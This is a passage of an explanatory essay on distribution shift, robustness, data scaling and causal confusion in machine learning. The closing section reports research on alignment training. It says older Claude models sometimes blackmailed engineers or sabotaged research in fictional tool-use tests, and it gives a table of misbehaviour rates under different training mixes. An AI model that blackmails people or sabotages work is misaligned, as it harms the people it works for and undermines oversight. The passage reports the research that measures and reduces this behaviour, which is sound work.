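Without renditions in its training data, CLIP kept only about 40% of its accuracy on most rendition test sets, whether it was trained on 4 million pictures or 57 million. Its performance on renditions fell to about the level of ImageNet models. Its effective robustness did not change on unusual photographs, including those in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

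The classifier for natural images was tuned to 98% precision, so up to about a million of the 57 million pictures may not have been natural images. Accuracy without any renditions may therefore be even lower. But the researchers also excluded ambiguous images such as collages, so the drop is not due only to removing renditions.

The two experiments are compatible. A model trained on many sketches can recognize a sketch of an object that appears mostly in photographs in its training data, but a model trained only on photographs does much worse on sketches. It is therefore important for training data to include a style, but this generalization is still useful because nobody has to collect examples of every object in that style.

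Natural images also helped somewhat with renditions, since a model trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point and raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points, so a mixture can cover two targets with little loss of accuracy on either.

It is harder to say how much of CLIP's advantage on unusual photographs comes from coverage. The internet contains many photographs of objects in odd positions, but they share no style that a classifier could use to find and remove them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised this problem in 2023, and the experiment on styles does not solve it.

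### What fine-tuning loses

Many users fine-tune a pretrained model, meaning they train it further on labelled examples from their own task. This can remove much of the robustness that pretraining provided. Radford and colleagues kept CLIP's image network fixed and trained only a final linear classifier on ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, about as much as the field had gained in three years, but average accuracy on the seven shifts fell slightly. Accuracy rose by almost six points on ImageNet-V2 but fell by 4.7 on ImageNet-R and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch.

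OpenAI compares a model trained on a benchmark to a student who revises only from past exam papers. The comparison fits the ImageNet-V2 result, since that test set is the most similar to the original ImageNet test set. Adapting CLIP with fewer ImageNet examples preserved more of its effective robustness. But with 16 examples per category, the adapted model only matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet and was less robust.

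Wortsman and colleagues found a simple way to recover some of the loss, which they describe in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021). They average the model's parameters before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁,

where θ₀ are the zero-shot parameters, θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, and α is between 0 and 1. Averaging the parameters of two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless one. Here it works because fine-tuning starts from θ₀, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the two. The averaged model is no larger or slower than the original.

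*The Geometry of Robustness* reports the effect on the small CLIP model:

| Small CLIP model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.4% | 61.9% | 48.3% | 77.6% | 50.1% |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3% | 70.6% | 45.1% | 65.6% | 36.6% |
| Averaged | 82.5% | 73.1% | 51.6% | 75.1% | 47.6% |

Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 12 points on ImageNet-R and 13.5 on ImageNet-A, and averaging recovered about four fifths of each loss. On the other three test sets, the averaged model did better than both models it came from. The user still has to choose α, and without labelled target data they can't directly tell which value is best for a particular target. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to language models, where averaging an early and a late version keeps the late version's accuracy and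 more of the early version's variety of answers.

### Extrapolation and bias

Fine-tuned models keep some of the benefit of pretraining, but only on certain shifts. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) examined 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some were substantially more robust on ImageNet-Sketch, but none had more than 1.8 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, even though the largest model had a billion parameters and had been trained on two billion image-caption pairs.

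Their explanation is that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to inputs unlike any in the fine-tuning data, but does not correct biases in those data. Suppose we fine-tune a classifier on photographs of cats and dogs, all taken by day, in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. The model may fail on photographs taken at night because the fine-tuning data include no dark images. It may also fail on cats outdoors, even though the data include some, because it relies too much on the background.

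Logistic regression shows why pretraining might help only at night. The loss on a case with inputs x and label y = 1 or −1 is ln(1 + e^(−y · w·x)), where w are the model's weights. Each training step changes w by a weighted sum of the training inputs. If one input measures darkness and is zero in every training photograph, its weight never changes. If the loss has a minimum and the steps are small enough, training therefore ends at

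w = w* + (the part of the initial weights perpendicular to all training inputs),

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data. Pretraining determines the weight on darkness, but the fine-tuning data determine the weight on the background, however good its initial value was.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on networks by changing ImageNet in four ways. They compared fine-tuned versions of two pretrained models with the same kind of network trained from scratch:

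| Change between source and target | New kind of input? | Effective robustness from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| A colour tint goes with the category only in the source | No | Close to zero |
| Categories change in frequency | No | Close to zero |
| Random tints appear only in the target | Yes | Substantial |
| Target images are upside down | Yes | Substantial |

Real shifts usually combine both problems. The researchers therefore split ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2 into images that could plausibly have come from ImageNet and images that could not. Pretraining helped much more with the second group in ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. It helped little with either group in ImageNet-V2, perhaps because that test set is harder than ImageNet but not very different from it.

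The theorem covers a linear model trained until its loss stops falling. A network fine-tuned more briefly may keep more of what it learned in pretraining, and averaging its parameters with those of the pretrained model also moves it back towards that model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also cite research in which pretraining reduced language models' reliance on a spurious feature by helping them learn from the few counterexamples in the data. They therefore call their conclusion a rule of thumb.

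If the rule is right, pretraining and methods that correct bias should complement each other. A test on satellite images used target data from later years and measured accuracy in the region where it was lowest. Pretraining improved this accuracy, as did retraining the last layer on data with equal numbers of examples from each group, and combining the two improved it most. The two methods corrected mostly different errors, and the combination corrected most of the errors that either one corrected alone.

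A second consequence is that the fine-tuning data can be small if they are unbiased, because pretraining provides the variety. Cohen-Wang and colleagues showed this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task is to tell whether a person is blond. Of the people pictured, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a model can learn to use gender as a cue and do badly on blond men.

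The researchers took 32 photographs of women and edited a copy of each to change the hair colour. Every face then appeared once as blond and once as not blond, so only hair colour could predict the label. Fine-tuning CLIP on these 64 images produced a model with high accuracy and much better performance on the worst group than its accuracy would predict. Fine-tuning on all of CelebA produced almost no such benefit. Networks trained from scratch on edited pairs were also robust, but needed many more pairs to reach similar accuracy. The edited images included no men, so CLIP depended on its pretraining to apply what it had learned to men.

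Editing also balances features that nobody has thought of, such as age or the style of the photograph. Taking equal numbers from each group was less effective. But editing is possible only when people know how the outcome appears in the data. Anyone can see what changes in a picture when a person's hair becomes blond, whereas making a septic copy of a healthy patient's record would require knowing which readings sepsis would change in that patient, and by how much.

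## Where more data or larger models do not help

CLIP's success is often credited to scale, which can mean more data from the same source, more varied data or a larger model. Most experiments change several of these together. Studies that separate them, mostly from 2025 and 2026, find that their effects differ.

### More data from the same source

In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) used an image generator to change the number of training images independently of their variety. The generator maps each point in an abstract space to an image resembling those in CIFAR-10. They drew training images from one half of the space and test images from another half that partly overlapped with it. Doubling the number of training images left the drop in accuracy almost unchanged, but drawing them from the whole space eliminated it. The training images then covered the entire test region, so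 the result is about coverage. They tried only one doubling, with one small network.

Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) ran a much larger test on commercial data in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*. They assembled eight prediction tasks: cooking times, delivery times, map routing, weather, a financial market, flight delays, bank fraud and the relevance of search results. The test data come from different queries than the training data in the search task, and from a later period in the other seven. They doubled the training set repeatedly from 10,000 rows to 5.12 million, then went up to about ten million where the data allowed. They kept the inputs and test sets fixed, and measured ID performance on rows set aside from the training period.

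More data mostly reduced error on the target. On many tasks the gains continued up to the largest training sets, although the market task levelled off at around a million rows. But the gains were small for the amount of data added. With 900 times as many rows, XGBoost's error on cooking times fell by only 2.5%, from 0.489 to 0.477. A better method, an ensemble of neural networks called TabPack, needed only 640,000 rows to reach the error that XGBoost reached with 5.12 million.

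For each task and method, Rubachev and colleagues fitted the target error E as a function of the number of training rows N:

E(N) = a · (N / 10,000)^(−b) + c.

On seven of the eight tasks, a single exponent b described all the methods almost as well as separate exponents did. For cooking times, b is 0.16, so each doubling of the data removes about 11% of the first term. Adding more rows of the same kind would not reduce the second term, c. It includes the randomness of the outcome, the effect of missing variables, and any loss from relationships that changed after the training period.

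These gains also depended on how the researchers chose each model's settings. They normally used validation data close to the target. For example, the validation data for cooking times came from December 21 to 27, and the test data started on December 28. They then repeated the experiment with validation data from the training period for neural networks and LightGBM, another method based on decision trees.

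The choice of validation data made little difference with small training sets but began to matter from about a million rows. On several tasks, as the training set grew, models chosen on ID data kept improving on ID data but got worse on the target. The effect was clearest for neural networks that predicted weather, flight delays and cooking times. LightGBM usually gained less on the target or got slightly worse. When the validation data were close to the target, performance on the target generally improved or stayed level.

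The best network size helps to explain the divergence. Rubachev and colleagues trained 95,700 networks with roughly 10,000 to 10 million parameters. On ID data, larger networks were better on almost all tasks, and their advantage grew with the training set. On the target, about 100,000 parameters were enough for the best performance on most tasks. Someone who tunes on ID data will therefore choose ever larger networks as the data grow, with little or no benefit on the target.

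### How noisy labels can make extra data harmful

*Accuracy on the wrong line* describes one way more data can raise ID accuracy but lower OOD accuracy. Suppose a few inputs, the signal features, fully determine the correct label, and the many other inputs, the nuisance features, are irrelevant. If some training labels are wrong, no rule based on the signal features can reproduce them, so a model that fits every training label must use nuisance features to memorize the errors.

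At the same error rate, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels. If 20% are wrong, the model has 60 to memorize among 300 cases and 600 among 3,000, so it relies on more nuisance features and gives them larger weights. This does limited harm on fresh source data, because the effects of the many nuisance features partly cancel out and the extra data also improve the model's use of the signal. But these small effects add up if a shift moves the nuisance features in a direction that opposes their weights.

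For example, suppose a linear classifier predicts class 1 when its score is positive, and scores one case at 2. It uses 40 nuisance features, each with a weight of 0.05, and the shift moves each feature by 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by 40 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1, to 1, so the prediction stays the same. If extra data have led the classifier to use 100 such features, the score falls by 2.5, to −0.5, and the prediction changes.

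The general theorem covers a classifier that uses k nuisance features with weights between τ and M in absolute value. Let γ be the average movement against the weights, σ a measure of how much each feature's movement varies, and C the highest score of any case. If C is at most τγk, the shift turns a positive prediction negative with a probability of at least

1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k · (τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

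In the example with 100 features, if C is 2 and σ is 0.5, then Γ is 2 and the probability is at least 86%. A shift in this direction harms only cases that the classifier put in class 1, while the opposite shift puts cases in the other class at risk.

The harm thus occurs only when the model has memorized wrong labels, there are many nuisance features, the shift opposes the weights on those features, and enough cases have scores near zero. Simulations with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features are consistent with this. More data improved ID accuracy with both clean and noisy labels, but it improved OOD accuracy only when the labels were clean and reduced it when they were noisy.

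The condition on the direction of the shift is probably the hardest to meet, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the weights, as Miller and colleagues' model of accuracy on the line implies. In the simulations, ID and OOD accuracy were inversely related when the shift was within 45° of directly opposing the weights, and this relationship gradually disappeared as the angle approached 90°. One realistic source of such a shift is a spurious feature whose relationship with the label weakens or reverses. The experiments on coloured digits and satellite images both included a spurious feature, but that feature alone did not produce the inverse relationship when the labels were clean.

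Rubachev and colleagues see the same pattern in their results, but they did not test whether noisy labels caused it. Flight delays and cooking times are partly random, and a large network can memorize random variation much as it memorizes wrong labels. More data may also have let a network learn finer details of the training period that no longer held later. Either explanation would fit the success of validation data from near the target, which lets training stop before such details do much harm.

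### Foundation models for tables

Some newer models for tabular data make better use of additional rows. A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN, is pretrained on a very large number of other tables, many of them synthetic. It then predicts the outcomes of new rows using labelled rows that the user supplies as context, without updating its parameters.

Rubachev and colleagues tested seven versions of such models with up to about a million rows of context. Even though the test data had shifted, TabPFN 3.5 and the Kumo models improved more consistently with added context than TabPFN 3 and TabICL 2 did. This is good evidence that better pretraining can make additional source data useful on a target. Larger Kumo models did not consistently gain more from added context than smaller ones. On the market, cooking and flight tasks, some models stopped improving or got worse with the largest contexts.

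The researchers then made the shift more severe by restricting the training rows. For weather, they trained only on rows from late spring 2023, validated on data from June, and tested on data from July. For flight delays, they trained on flights from March to December 2020, during the pandemic, to predict delays in 2024. For cooking times, they trained on the earliest quarter of the data. Adding more rows from these periods could not supply the missing seasons or years.

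They also gave TabPFN 3.5 between 5,000 and 40,000 validation rows from near the target as part of its context. These rows helped a lot, especially in larger numbers. But as the researchers added more rows from the restricted training period, performance on the target eventually fell on all three tasks, possibly because the validation rows were diluted. With 10,000 training rows, 40,000 validation rows make up 80% of the context, but with 640,000 training rows they make up only 6%.

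An ordinary neural network was more stable and often improved as the training set grew. It used the validation rows only to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and it did about as well with 5,000 of them as with 40,000. A fairly small labelled sample from near the target may therefore be enough for a model to benefit from a much larger source dataset.

A separate test did not find these models especially robust to distribution shift. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) compared nine of them on three TableShift tasks: loan repayment, voter turnout and lead in children's blood. Two of the models needed too much computation to run on the voting data. AUC was between 0.003 and 0.060 lower on out-of-distribution data than on in-distribution data, and models that scored higher in distribution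 tended to score higher out of distribution too.

This does not conflict with the divergence that Rubachev and colleagues found, because the largest training set here had 37,548 rows, far below a million. Loza and colleagues also conclude that pretraining on real tables does not make a model more robust than pretraining on artificial ones. That comparison is unreliable because they count Google's TabFM among the models trained on real data but describe its training tables as artificial.

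### Larger models

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) compared a larger discriminative classifier, the ordinary kind that learns P(Y | X) directly, with a generative one. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds shown against land or water backgrounds, replacing a ResNet-50 with the deeper ResNet-152 did not improve accuracy.

A generative classifier instead learns P(X | Y), a model of what the inputs in each class look like. It then predicts the class y with the highest P(x | y) · P(y). The table compares ERM with generative classifiers. The last two columns give accuracy on the target for Camelyon17, on the worst region of the target for the satellite images, and on the worst group for the others:

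| Benchmark | ID, ERM | ID, generative | Under shift, ERM | Under shift, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 (tumours) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

On CivilComments, the generative model was better on the worst group even when both kinds of model had the same architecture and number of parameters, so size does not explain the difference there. Size may contribute to the difference on images, where the generative model had 395 million parameters and ResNet-50 had 26 million.

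Li and colleagues attribute the generative model's advantage to having to model the whole image, including the bird. A discriminative model can classify most waterbirds correctly from the water alone, and its loss on those images then becomes so small that they contribute little to further training. Results on CivilComments support this explanation: the training signal from typical comments quickly faded for the discriminative model but not for the generative one.

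This approach also assumes that the features that predict the label most consistently in the source will remain reliable. In a simulation where the stable feature was very precise, a simple generative classifier made little use of the spurious feature after as few as 16 examples. When Li and colleagues made the stable feature four times as noisy, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both source and target. Generative classifiers for images are also currently too slow to be practical, because they must run a large model many times for each possible class. Since the researchers trained every model from scratch, the results do not show how much of the advantage would remain after pretraining.

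In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve pathology foundation models trained on tissue images. They altered the test images in eleven ways, such as changing the stain or adding blur. The correlation between a model's size and its robustness was between 0.15 and 0.55, depending on the dataset, and robustness levelled off at around 300 to 600 million parameters. They also grouped similar images and tested each model on groups left out of its final training step. The correlation between size and AUC on these groups was only 0.22.

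The foundation models were still more robust than ordinary ResNets, so pretraining on tissue images probably helped. Yajnik and colleagues conclude that data quality and diversity matter more than model size. This is plausible, but the twelve models differ in architecture and training data as well as size, and the study did not vary any of these separately.

In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison. They tested small, medium and large versions of five models that predict how physical systems such as waves and fluids develop. Testing each model on eight kinds of system gave 40 combinations. The large version was the best of the three in 23 of them, but error fell with each increase in size in only 45% of combinations, and a quarter of the medium and large versions did worse than the small one. Pretraining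 did not reliably help either. Among models of the same size, it increased the error in 15 of the 40 combinations.

### More varied data

Chu and colleagues also varied the complexity of the training data while keeping the amount fixed. Training on mostly complex examples instead of mostly simple ones lowered the average error on familiar conditions from 0.240 to 0.224. It also lowered the average error from 0.436 to 0.424 when the systems changed faster or more slowly between frames than in training. The researchers still describe robustness as worse, because the average ratio of shifted to familiar error rose from 4.3 to 5.0.

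For most users, the lower error matters more than the higher ratio. The ratio rose because error fell proportionally more on familiar conditions, and because the average ratio gives a lot of weight to systems that are very easy to predict. On the easiest system, the typical error under familiar conditions was only 0.011, so even a small increase in error produces a large ratio. The complex mixture's disadvantage was that it increased error by up to 8% for slow, simple systems compared with a balanced mixture, although it reduced error by up to 9.5% for fast, complex ones.

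Weather models provide a more direct test of what happens when one kind of case is missing from the training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained the model FourCastNet five times on each of five versions of global weather data from 1979 to 2015. They then tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones, the strongest kind, from 2018 to 2023. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centre, and in these data Category 5 begins at roughly 970 hPa.

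| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| All data | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
| Strong tropical cyclones (Categories 3 to 5) removed everywhere | Far too weak, with pressure barely below 980 hPa |
| Strong tropical cyclones removed from the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific only | Below 970 hPa for many storms in that ocean |

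When a weather model trained without strong cyclones began a forecast with a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. The missing storms caused this failure, not the smaller dataset, because a version trained on the same amount of data with strong cyclones included did not fail this way. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, since the model without strong cyclones predicted global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones about as well as the model trained on all the data.

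The last row of the table shows that the model could apply what it had learned in one ocean to another. This worked only when the storms were physically similar. The training data also contained many storms from outside the tropics, which often have equally low pressure, but they did not help because a different mechanism drives them.

The same group found a similar pattern in rainfall, reported in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026). In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm for that area in the training data. Two of three leading AI models still predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. The researchers found evidence that the models had learned from comparable storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, but no evidence that they had extrapolated from weaker rain near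 Dubai. This evidence is less direct than in the cyclone experiment because the researchers did not retrain the models without the comparable storms.

Newer weather models are much better, at least on the kinds of storm in their training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) found that an AI model called FGN predicted the locations of about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025 better than a leading physics-based system. But FGN still tended to underestimate the strongest winds, even after further training on data with stronger winds. Its main training dataset, ERA5, has the same bias, and more data with that bias would be unlikely to help.

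Data about cyclones themselves did help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a global model trained on a cyclone database as well as general weather data. It predicted storm strength better than specialized regional models, even though its input data were much coarser. The paper concludes that large-scale weather data contain more information about a cyclone's strength than researchers had recognized, so the database may have helped partly by training the model to use that information.

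### What relevant data cost

The most useful data are often the hardest to obtain. Rain as heavy as Dubai's in 2024 occurs there about once in 150 years, so a forecaster cannot wait for more local examples. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) propose making artificial ones, using a weather model to find small changes to a real hurricane's starting conditions that would make the storm more extreme. In one case, they redirected Hurricane Fiona (2022) along a path like that of Hurricane Sandy (2012), and the altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's.

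They suggest, among other things, using such storms as training data. That would avoid the wait, but any mistakes the weather model makes about extreme storms would carry over into the new data. Chu and colleagues could likewise generate as many physical examples as they needed, because the equations were known. When scientists run experiments because they do not know the equations, each new condition requires materials and laboratory time.

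Companies get many of their labels from their normal operations. A delivery firm, for example, learns how long each delivery took as soon as it is over. In medicine, the number of patients limits how many labeled cases can be collected, even when the records already exist. The University of Michigan's health system had 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis in about 11 months, so it would need about four months to collect 1,000 cases. A hospital with a tenth as many patients would need more than three years, and for a disease a hundred times rarer than sepsis, even Michigan would need about 35 years. Pooling records from many hospitals is faster, but the data then include differences in how the hospitals define and record the disease.

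The mix of patients can also change during a long collection period, as it did within weeks of COVID-19's arrival. A hospital may therefore do better to use recent local records to choose between existing models than to wait until it has enough to train its own. If 5,000 records are enough to choose between models, as they were for the neural networks in the three tabular tasks, Michigan could collect them in about six weeks. But only about 330 of those patients would have sepsis, so small differences between models would be hard to detect.

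## Whether enough scale would make assumptions unnecessary

Experiments on existing models cannot settle what a far larger model, trained on far more data, would do. Some AI alignment researchers have argued that a model trained only to predict a fixed dataset can learn the wrong causal relationships, however large the model and the dataset become. They call this causal confusion.

### The argument from causal confusion

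Their usual example is a person who wears shorts and buys ice cream when it is sunny. The data record the person's clothes and purchases but not the weather. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of days are sunny. The person wears shorts on 80% of sunny days and 20% of other days, and buys ice cream on 60% of sunny days and 10% of other days, regardless of clothing. In the records, the person then buys ice cream on 50% of days with shorts and 20% of days without.

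The argument starts from the premise that such passive data fit several causal structures. Three explanations match these records exactly, but they make different predictions once somebody intervenes:

| Explanation of the same records | Days with ice cream if a rule requires shorts | Days with shorts if someone delivers ice cream daily |
|---|---|---|
| Shorts make the person want ice cream | 50% | 50% |
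| Planning to buy ice cream makes the person wear shorts | 35% | 71% |
| Sunshine causes both | 35% | 50% |

Another million days of the same data would not show which of the three explanations is correct, because all three imply the same percentages. A larger model could represent any of them with equally low training loss, so its predictions under the rule about shorts depend on something other than the data, such as its architecture or chance.

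More varied data do not necessarily help either. In the proponents' numbers, a person in shorts buys ice cream on 90% of sunny days and 25% of other days. If 80% of the days with shorts are sunny in one city and 20% in another, the correct probabilities of a purchase are 77% and 38%. ERM trained on an equal mixture of data from the two cities predicts 57.5% for both. A missing variable causes this outcome shift, and recording the city would solve it.

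Causal confusion does not make predictions worse while the city stays unchanged, but it matters when people use the model to choose actions, because an action is an intervention. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* applies the argument to language models. They learn from a static dataset but later have to predict the consequences of what they do, so developers may be partly scaling the wrong thing. The argument's original proponents did not expect causal confusion to rule out very capable systems. They thought it was more likely to stop models from reasoning with human concepts, and they considered it an open question whether fine-tuning could correct it.

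### Objections and replies

Critics answered that text differs from other passive data because it contains reports of experiments, explanations of mechanisms and warnings about correlation. They added that people also learn most of their science from books. The proponents accepted that a model could learn to imitate causal reasoning from text but doubted that it would do so reliably or use the reasoning in its own predictions.

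This objection is strong. The ambiguity in the table shrinks once the data include a description of a school that made shorts compulsory, and ERM can learn from that description as it can from any other text. But text helps only with interventions that somebody has tried and described, or whose effects follow from those of known interventions.

The critics also cited few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, solved mathematical word problems this way without fine-tuning on them. The proponents replied that doing well on one distribution of problems is different from doing mathematics robustly. The critics' optimism about mathematics has held up well. Mathematics is now GPT-6 Astra's strongest field, and the model set a record on a mathematics index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, as Lee reports in *GPT-6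 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. However, mathematics is an easy case for scale because a well-posed problem states everything needed to solve it, while the shorts example is hard because it leaves out the weather.

The proponents were more optimistic about models with access to tools, though they added that tools do not settle how a model reasons internally. In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that no change to a model's parameters can supply a fact that is absent from both its training data and the data available when it is used, such as a recent event or the contents of a private document, whereas a system with a search tool can look for it. They acknowledge that their formal statement of this point is true by design, but it still has practical consequences.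 For example, a system with a search tool could look up how Michigan defines sepsis, though it could not find the effect of an intervention that nobody has tried.

Another objection was that a deep network can infer an unrecorded factor from its effects on the recorded data. The proponents replied that static data cannot confirm which hidden factor is the right one, or what value it takes. That is correct, but prediction does not always require such confirmation. If the records also include sunscreen sales that closely track the sunshine, a model trained on both cities can give nearly the right probability in each. Larger datasets often have more information about each case as well as more cases, which weakens the claim about varied data. It weakens the claim about interventions less, because sunscreen could have any of several causal relationships with shorts.

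A related suggestion is that large models will come to learn true causal explanations because these compress the data best. If the data record only shorts and ice cream, however, a direct link between the two takes three numbers to describe, while the true explanation, with its hidden cause, takes five. But if the data also cover sunglasses, cold drinks and a hundred other purchases, a single hidden cause becomes a much shorter description than a separate link between every pair. Broader data therefore probably do make the true explanation easier to learn in many cases, but they don't guarantee that a model will learn it.

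### What robustness to many shifts requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that does well under many shifts, whatever its architecture or training, must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates the data.

In their setting, an agent observes some variables and makes a decision, such as a diagnosis, which earns a score. Its regret is the gap between its expected score and the best achievable one. The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant. The agent must also handle random mixtures of such interventions.

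The proof recovers the causal model by finding the mixtures at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a doctor must say whether patients are ill, knows nothing about them individually, and scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. We describe to the doctor a series of imaginary wards, each with a different fraction q of patients whom someone has infected, and the rest left alone. An ideal doctor switches from "well" to "ill" when the probability of illness reaches 50%. If the switch happens at q = 37.5%, the usual rate of illness must be 20%, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5.

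Decisions also reveal the direction of causation. A good doctor who learns that a drug has made every patient cough will stop treating coughs as evidence of flu, because coughing does not cause flu. The same doctor would still treat smoking as a risk factor for lung disease if a lottery decided who smokes, because smoking causes lung disease.

If the doctor is imperfect, the conclusions are less precise. When the regret can be as high as 0.1, a switch at 37.5% is consistent with any usual rate of illness from 12% to 28%. Richens and Everitt proved that, for small regret, the maximum error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret, and that the model may lack weak causal links. They also proved the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to choose well under these shifts and for any other goal that depends on the same variables.

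The theorem has several conditions:

- The decision must not influence the variables that determine the score. Diagnosis qualifies, but treatment does not. Richens and Everitt expect that the result extends to such cases.
- The best decision must depend on the distribution, since otherwise one fixed decision would work everywhere.
- The agent must have low regret under all mixtures of local interventions on every variable that affects the score, including variables it cannot observe.
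- The result holds for almost all environments. The exceptions need a precise coincidence, such as a variable that changes the spread of an outcome but never its average.

The agent in the theorem also knows which shift has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because adapting to an unknown shift is at least as hard.

The third condition is by far the most demanding, and few applications need anything close to it. A sepsis model may have to handle older patients and new testing policies, but not every conceivable change to human physiology. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to encode some causal knowledge, but less than a full causal model. The theorem is therefore compatible with the tabular study in which models with all features beat models with only causal ones, because the real shifts in that study covered a tiny part of the range the theorem assumes.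 It shows only that the agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model, which does not require a diagram of causes inside the network.

The theorem also leaves open how an agent acquires such a model. Richens and Everitt point out that training across many environments rewards causal knowledge, but that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. Their result therefore supports the pessimistic conclusion about scale only if the premise about passive data is also true. In one of their examples, a disease causes symptoms, and source data alone cannot establish the direction of causation without extra assumptions. Unlabelled data from a target where the disease has become more common could in principle establish it, because the symptoms would become more common too. Invariant risk minimization is a method for finding similar information in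 labelled environments.

### Current language models

The premise that the training data are passive is only partly true of current language models. Their pretraining text describes a vast number of interventions, and developers then train them on tasks where they act and receive feedback.

Passive data can also be enough when nothing relevant is hidden. In the board game Othello, the moves fully determine the state of the board, unlike records of clothes and purchases, which do not determine the weather. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment in which a small GPT model learned to predict legal Othello moves and developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers edited this representation, the model's predictions changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution.

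Models can also gather evidence about causes while people use them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built AI research agents from Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to reduce problems such as deception and flattery in other models. The agents searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, measured the result and tried again. Their best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours. An agent that changes one thing and measures what happens gets the kind of data missing from the shorts example, so the argument from passive data, as it stands, does not apply to such a system.

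Even so, two models that do equally well on familiar tests can differ a lot elsewhere. Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. None of the six met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Progress is fast. The leading models had averaged 65% in October, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*.

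This result is some evidence for the conclusion that good test scores do not determine behaviour under a shift. It is weaker evidence for the premise that the same data fit several structures, because the two models come from different companies and learned from different data. The mix of tasks may also explain part of the gap. Astra's predecessor led the overall index by 166 to 164 but trailed in software engineering by 164 to 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues found in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on another set of 206 professional tasks, in fields from chip design to law. Hong and colleagues add that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks.

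### What alignment training carries over

Alignment training, which teaches a model how it should behave, tests this more directly because researchers can vary the data while keeping the model fixed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour. Models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the documents. This supports the premise that one dataset fits several underlying rules. It also shows that other passive data can influence which rule a model learns.

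Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied failures that arose from a distribution shift. Older Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers or sabotaged research in fictional dilemmas where they could use tools. Almost all of their safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often it misbehaved across three such tests:

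| Additional training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

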